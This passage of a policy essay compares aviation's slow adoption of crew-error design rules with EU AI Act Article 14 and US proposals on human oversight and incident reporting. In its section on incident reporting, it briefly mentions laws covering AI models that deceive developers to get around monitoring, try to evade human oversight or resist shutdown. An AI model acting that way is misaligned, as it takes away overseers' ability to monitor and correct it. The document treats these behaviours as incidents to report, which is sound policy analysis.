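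Both changes could be sensible. People who have learned what an agent does well may stop approving every trivial action and step in when something looks wrong, which the draft European standard would call a move toward continuous monitoring. But people could also be growing complacent about most of the work and catching only the obvious mistakes. Anthropic's data do not show which explanation is right, because they measure how often people stepped in, not how many harmful actions people missed. The company also has a commercial interest in showing that people can use its agents safely with less supervision.

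Article 14 can apply to an agent used for a high-risk purpose, but some of its wording fits a single output better than a long series of actions. A person can easily override a score, but reversing an agent's fortieth step may mean undoing the thirty-nine before it, and some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone.

### The case against oversight mandates

Ben Green, a researcher on technology policy, made the best-known argument against such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies and found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask. He also found that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms, because a human overseer reassures the public without fixing the algorithm. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed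 to catch it.

Green proposed what he called institutional oversight, which would put the burden of proof on the agency that plans to use an algorithm. The agency would first have to justify using one at all and give evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the plan before the agency could go ahead. Green did not want to remove people from decisions.

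His second argument depends partly on the first, because the reassurance would be justified if overseers caught most serious errors. The JRC experiment supports him on discrimination, but neither it nor the study of doctors shows that oversight fails everywhere. The argument is also weaker against the AI Act than against a policy that only requires a person to sign off on decisions, because the Act also requires providers to meet standards of accuracy, robustness and data quality. They therefore cannot legally use an overseer as a substitute for a sound system.

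Other researchers have tried to improve oversight instead of replacing it. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), proposed designing institutions on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or badly motivated, for example by having several people decide together and by checking the overseers. Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), argued that an overseer needs the power to affect what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and suitable intentions.

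Article 14 covers the first two fairly well, through its requirements on overriding, stopping, understanding and interpreting the system. Its provision on automation bias partly covers the third. The article does little about overseers' intentions, which seem to have been part of the problem in the JRC experiment, where participants put their employers' interests first. Providers cannot prevent this through the design of the system, and some employers may not want it prevented.

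Green's demand for evidence is easier to meet within the present law. Article 14 does not explicitly require providers to show through human testing that overseers catch errors, but the draft standard's clause on testing for automation bias could add such a requirement for providers that choose to follow it. A useful test would include cases in which the system is wrong, and record both the errors people catch and the correct outputs they overturn.

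## What does the aviation delay suggest for regulating human oversight of AI?

Aviation is a popular model for AI regulation. In September 2026 Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, suggested that AI may eventually need a safety regime like the one for civil aviation. People who make this comparison are usually thinking of the parts of aviation safety that work best, such as software certification and accident investigation. The crew-error rule was slow to arrive, but it is more relevant to human oversight of AI, because in both cases a person has to understand an automated system well enough to correct it.

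### Who has made the comparison

The Straits Times reported Teo's remark in *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety* and asked aviation experts about it. Hassan Shahidi, head of the Flight Safety Foundation, said that aviation investigators try to prevent the next accident rather than assign blame, and that AI needs the same habit. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), the law professor Chatzipanagiotis makes a similar argument about the EU's AI Act, that the EU should separate the reporting of AI incidents from liability and set up independent bodies to investigate them.

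Others want to copy aviation's standards. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) uses DO-178, the standard for aircraft software, as proof that regulators can set measurable safety thresholds for complex systems. The paper cites a limit of one failure per billion hours for critical functions such as flight control and reports that no commercial crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified under the standard.

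That record is impressive, but it concerns a different kind of failure. At Nagoya, 264 people died even though the autopilot did what its designers intended. The billion-hour figure also comes from the FAA's guidance on system safety, while DO-178 mainly prescribes how carefully developers must write and check their code. Neither measures how often a crew will misunderstand the system, and the FAA considers it impractical to limit that rate.

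*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) proposes applying aviation's documentation requirements to the documents that specify how an AI system should behave, but acknowledges that they do not transfer to the system itself. A regulator could use this idea to check whether an overseer's instructions are complete, but not whether the overseer catches errors.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the Boeing 737 MAX crashes to argue that letting companies certify their own products creates dangerous conflicts of interest, especially under commercial pressure.

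Critics have objected to the comparison with aviation for different reasons. Alan Tan, a specialist in aviation law, told The Straits Times that nobody disputes the need for rigorous aircraft safety, whereas there is little agreement on how far to prioritize safety in AI. General Aviation News (2024) carried the complaint that aviation is a bad model because manufacturers need the FAA's approval before they can do anything with a design, which can take more than a decade and makes the agency averse to risk. The crew-error case shows another problem with prior approval, because the FAA approved every new airliner in advance between 1996 and 2013 but had no general rule requiring it to ask whether the cockpit would lead crews into error.

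### Owners, deadlines and public tracking

The FAA knew about mode confusion in 1996, but that knowledge alone did not produce a rule. A regulator also seems to need someone responsible for writing the rule, a deadline, and a public record of progress.

The advisory committee moved the draft alerting rule through quickly in 2004 because a joint safety team had set a deadline, but the FAA then took more than five years to propose the rule.

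But a problem can go unsolved even when an agency publicly presses for a fix for years. Since 2008 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has recommended equipment called ADS-B In, which shows pilots where nearby aircraft are, according to WTOP News' *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as ‘watered-down’ after 67 deaths* (2026). The board publishes the status of its recommendations, but they are not binding, according to Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation*. The FAA had not acted on this one when an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. The board concluded that the equipment would have prevented the collision.

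Even then, Congress struggled to agree on a requirement. A Senate bill fell one vote short in the House. The NTSB (2026) objected that the House's own bill would not carry out many of the board's recommendations. The House passed a bill by 396 votes to 10 in April 2026, but the two chambers were still negotiating in late July (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*).

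Lawmakers can also waive or postpone their own deadlines. Congress exempted two 737 MAX models from its deadline for modern crew alerts, and the EU postponed its high-risk AI duties six days before most of them were due to apply. A deadline is more useful if something happens automatically when it passes. On the EU's new dates, the duties will apply whether or not the standards are ready.

### Duties on operators and duties on designers

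Aviation regulators found it easier to ask more of pilots than of designers. The 1996 team wanted the FAA to require airlines to improve training but only encourage manufacturers to build clearer displays. The AI Act similarly puts training first. Its duty to improve staff's AI literacy has applied since February 2025, while the duty to design high-risk systems for oversight will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

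This order is not inevitable. EU lawmakers put both duties in the same law. Article 14 covers the design, and Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to trained staff with enough authority. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) treats the two articles as a pair. In medicine, the designer's duty came first. Regulators already certify some AI tools as medical devices, and Eye News' *Using medical AI as autopilot risks deskilling of clinicians* describes a proposal by doctors and aviation safety experts to regulate users' competence as well.

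Regulators can also reasonably start with operators, because an airline can retrain its pilots in months but may keep an aircraft for decades. Employers also control workload, which Laux and Ruschemeier identified as a cause of automation bias that providers cannot fix through design.

The danger is that training becomes a substitute for better design. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a study in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans. Their clinical expertise did not protect them from automation bias, which accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

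*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommends that designers keep to a consistent design philosophy, particularly in systems they expect to upgrade, and explain any departure from it to existing users. Airline pilots take a course on the differences when they move to a new aircraft type, but an AI overseer may get no warning that an update has changed how the system behaves. Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not mention updates.

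### Expert assessors

How well a performance-based rule works depends on the people who judge whether a product meets it. The FAA was struggling to keep human factors specialists when it adopted the crew-error rule. Europe's national authorities will face a similar demand under Article 14, because they will have to decide whether oversight is "effective".

The FAA will need AI specialists too. CSET's *Governing AI with Existing Authorities* found that the agency generally has the legal powers to govern AI in aircraft and air traffic control, but its rules have gaps. The study also found that a lack of in-house expertise could hold back AI safety work across the federal government.

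In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* (June 2026), Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, described what can happen when a government starts approving products without a standard or enough experts. He argued that a supposedly voluntary US testing program had become a licensing system for the most advanced AI models. By his account, nobody knew what a company had to do to pass, including the officials in charge, so he expected them to refuse every request for a general release. He added that the staff of the government's AI testing center had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of that period. This is one critic's account of a fast-moving dispute, but it resembles Cessna's fear of waiting for one of the FAA's few specialists.

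A more specific rule would need fewer experts to apply it. A regulator could require a provider to plant errors in a system's output and measure how many the overseers catch. A few specialists would still have to write the test and decide whether the planted errors were realistic, but ordinary inspectors could then use it. Aviation's ban on using a switch position as a mode indication works in much the same way.

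Assessors also need to be independent, and government assessors, like private ones, can have conflicts of interest. In September 2026 the FAA began limited use of SMART, an AI tool that predicts congestion and makes recommendations to air traffic managers. Twenty-five Democratic lawmakers asked the agency to suspend the trial until it explained the safety testing, controller training and oversight. The FAA was also negotiating for an ownership stake in the company that makes the tool, according to AVweb's *FAA Seeks Ownership Stake in Air Traffic AI Contractor*. If it gets the stake, the FAA will part-own a company whose tool it both uses and regulates for safety.

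### Products already in use

The crew-error rule did not apply to most of the existing fleet, and the AI Act will likewise not apply to most high-risk systems already on the market until their design changes significantly.

This exemption might matter much less for AI, because new models appear quickly. Epoch AI, a research organization, maintains an index of AI capabilities. According to its 2026 data insight on GPT-4's lead, the top position changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leader held it for about seven weeks. A rule that covered only new models would therefore apply to the most capable ones within a few months.

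But Epoch measured how long a model led, not how long people kept using it. An employer that has connected a scoring system to its payroll and recruitment software has little reason to replace it every seven weeks. The high-risk systems that Article 14 covers may therefore stay in use long after newer models appear, as airliners do, at least in offices that are reluctant to change software.

A law can avoid some of this by regulating the company instead of the product. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that rules tied to a model's characteristics soon go out of date, and that the law should cover the large companies that develop the most powerful AI. Such a law could apply to everything a company offers, regardless of when each product was released. The proposal does not cover narrow systems, such as those that process insurance claims,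 so it would leave out many of the systems for which the EU requires human oversight.

### Interim guidance and voluntary commitments

Aviation provides evidence both for and against voluntary measures. The joint safety program and the pilots' reports, both voluntary, helped make flying safer. But the FAA could go longer without a crew-error rule because it had issue papers and policy memoranda, and because manufacturers were expected to follow Europe's rule.

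On September 29, 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a voluntary commitment at the White House. The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* called this kind of self-regulation "tantamount today to no regulation". It is too early to know whether the companies will change what they do.

In its first two months, the commitment did not remove the pressure for a law. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* expected bills on frontier AI safety to gain momentum, though the president could still veto them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. The crew-error rule never had that kind of public attention, so the FAA could let it wait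 without much political damage.

Interim measures are also less useful when they are secret, because one manufacturer cannot learn from another's unpublished issue papers. Ball worried that any US standard for AI models might stay secret too, because the testing program was classified.

Contracts are another stopgap. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that until late 2027, contracts will determine whether a human can really take over from an AI system, if anything does. A large employer could refuse to buy a hiring system without evidence from trials with recruiters. But job applicants, who would suffer most from an error the recruiter missed, are not parties to that contract.

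### Where the comparison fails

Regulators license pilots, who also train on each aircraft type they fly. Engineers Ireland's *Highest of safety standards* describes a paper by researchers at MIT and elsewhere, who estimated that becoming an airline captain takes about 15 years, including a degree and time as a co-pilot. The crew-error rule assumes that the people using the equipment are qualified and trained. Most AI overseers need no license, so a designer who copied this assumption would rely on skills that many of them lack.

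Airliners need a regulator's approval in advance, but for most uses on the AI Act's high-risk list, including recruitment, the provider assesses its own system. So the regulator's experts may see the design only after something has gone wrong.

The United States has no body for AI comparable to the NTSB, which investigates aviation and other transportation accidents and had 416 employees in September 2025, according to its *FY2027 Budget Submission*. AI's harms can also be harder to notice than a plane crash. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), which uses aviation as a precedent for AI regulation, accepts that AI's harms are systemic while aviation's are physical. For example, a hiring system can reject thousands of good applicants without any of them knowing there is something to investigate.

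An airliner's crew has a fairly stable set of tasks, and the manufacturer can list them. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) recommends learning from aviation's documentation and outside checks, but warns that AI may gain unforeseen capabilities, pose risks during development, or be used in ways nobody predicted. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) says that what an evaluation should measure is more contested for AI than for an aircraft.

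At the pace Epoch recorded, the top position would change about ten times during the EU's 16-month postponement for recruitment and similar systems. A delay that might be tolerable for airliners could therefore leave regulators with rules for AI systems that no longer exist. But people change much more slowly than models. Pilots in 1996 trusted automation they did not fully understand, as doctors do now. A rule about whether people notice errors should stay relevant longer than one about a particular kind of model.

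### Mandate early or wait for methods?

The FAA adopted its rule only after experts had spent years discussing how to apply it. The EU, by contrast, passed its law in 2024, and the standard that should explain how to comply with it was still a draft in late 2026.

The best argument for waiting is that companies cannot comply with a requirement no one understands. They may spend money on the wrong changes or be unable to release anything. Makers of electric air taxis had a similar problem. No company had a type certificate by December 2025, according to Mondaq's *Congress Seeks To Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification*, and executives complained that the FAA had not made clear which standards their new designs had to meet.

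The effect of a missing standard depends on whether a product can be used without it. Air taxis need approval before they can carry passengers, so uncertainty keeps them on the ground. Ball described something similar for AI models. Conventional airliners could be approved under older rules, so new cockpits went into service without a general check for crew error. Most high-risk AI systems are in the same position as those airliners. While regulators wait for better methods, employers can keep using the systems and overseers can keep missing errors.

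Waiting is worthwhile only if someone uses the time to improve the methods. The FAA held a finished draft for almost nine years and still expected to refine the methods afterwards. In the more recent debate about collision warnings, FAA head Bryan Bedford argued against waiting. He told Reuters in July 2026 that he preferred a quicker improvement to a perfect one that could be six or seven years away (Shepardson).

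An early mandate has drawbacks too. The EU's postponement penalized companies that prepared for the original date, and it may lead others to expect another delay. But the law made the problem harder to ignore. The European Commission asked for a standard because the AI Act needed one, and the draft now includes a clause on testing for automation bias.

The early mandate looks like the better policy for human oversight, provided the law starts with duties that do not depend on a settled method. A provider can already record how often overseers reject the system's output, report serious failures, and run a trial with planted errors. It can publish the trial results without an agreed passing score, which the regulator can set later, when it has results from many systems to compare.

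This approach would still be poor if the regulator never took the second step, so the law needs to set a date for it.

### Review clauses, incident reports and deployed systems

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI developers, requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year from 2027 whether to update definitions such as "frontier model". This should help the law keep up with the technology, but the legislature can ignore the recommendations, as the FAA could ignore those it received on cockpit automation in 1996. The law would be stronger if it required the legislature to respond publicly to each recommendation by a fixed date.

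AI lawmakers have copied incident reporting more readily than any other aviation practice. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) cites the theory that sufficiently complex systems will inevitably have severe accidents over time, which makes it important to learn from smaller ones. The table compares several laws and bills.

| Measure | Status | Time allowed for a report |
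|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Law, 2024 | Normally 15 days, less for the most serious cases |
| California SB 53 | Law, 2025 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York RAISE Act | Law, signed in 2025, in force from January 2027 | 72 hours |
| Utah HB 286 | Failed in 2026 | 15 days |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Federal bill, 2026 | 7 days |

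The 1996 team wanted regulators to look for precursors as well as accidents, and two of these measures do this for AI oversight. SB 53 covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. The federal bill would require developers to report models that try to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Neither measure would give a regulator much information about lapses by the human overseer, such as a recruiter approving every score without reading it.

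Reporting rules can also meet strong opposition. The White House called Utah's bill "unfixable", and the bill died in the state senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). In Congress, the original FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding their own audit and incident-reporting duties. One of its sponsors proposed in November to let more protective state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

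Reports are more useful if someone independent investigates them. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* recommends considering a safety board that could look for root causes. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*, Senator Edward Markey's bill would create a five-member board with the power to demand evidence, a duty to publish its findings, and an anonymous system for reporting near misses. The board would focus on cybersecurity, so a biased hiring system would probably fall outside its work. It would also have no regulatory power, so a regulator could leave its good recommendations undone for a long time, as happened with the NTSB's recommendation on ADS-B In.

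Utah could try a smaller version. StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* describes a plan by Michelle Sipics of the Aspen Policy Academy for companies that get exemptions from state rules while they test AI products. These companies would pledge to publish the findings of any incident investigation. The state has some leverage because a company that wants the exemption has a reason to sign.

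Laws can also apply to systems already in use. SB 53's reporting duty falls on the developer, so it covers frontier models released before the law took effect. The 2024 AI Act set a deadline of August 2030 for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities to comply. A similar deadline for private employers would close much of the gap the EU has left, and it could be phased in, as the retrofit of older 737 MAX aircraft was. Employers could start by repeating the planted-error trial every year with the recruiters who use the system, and again after any update that changes how it scores people.
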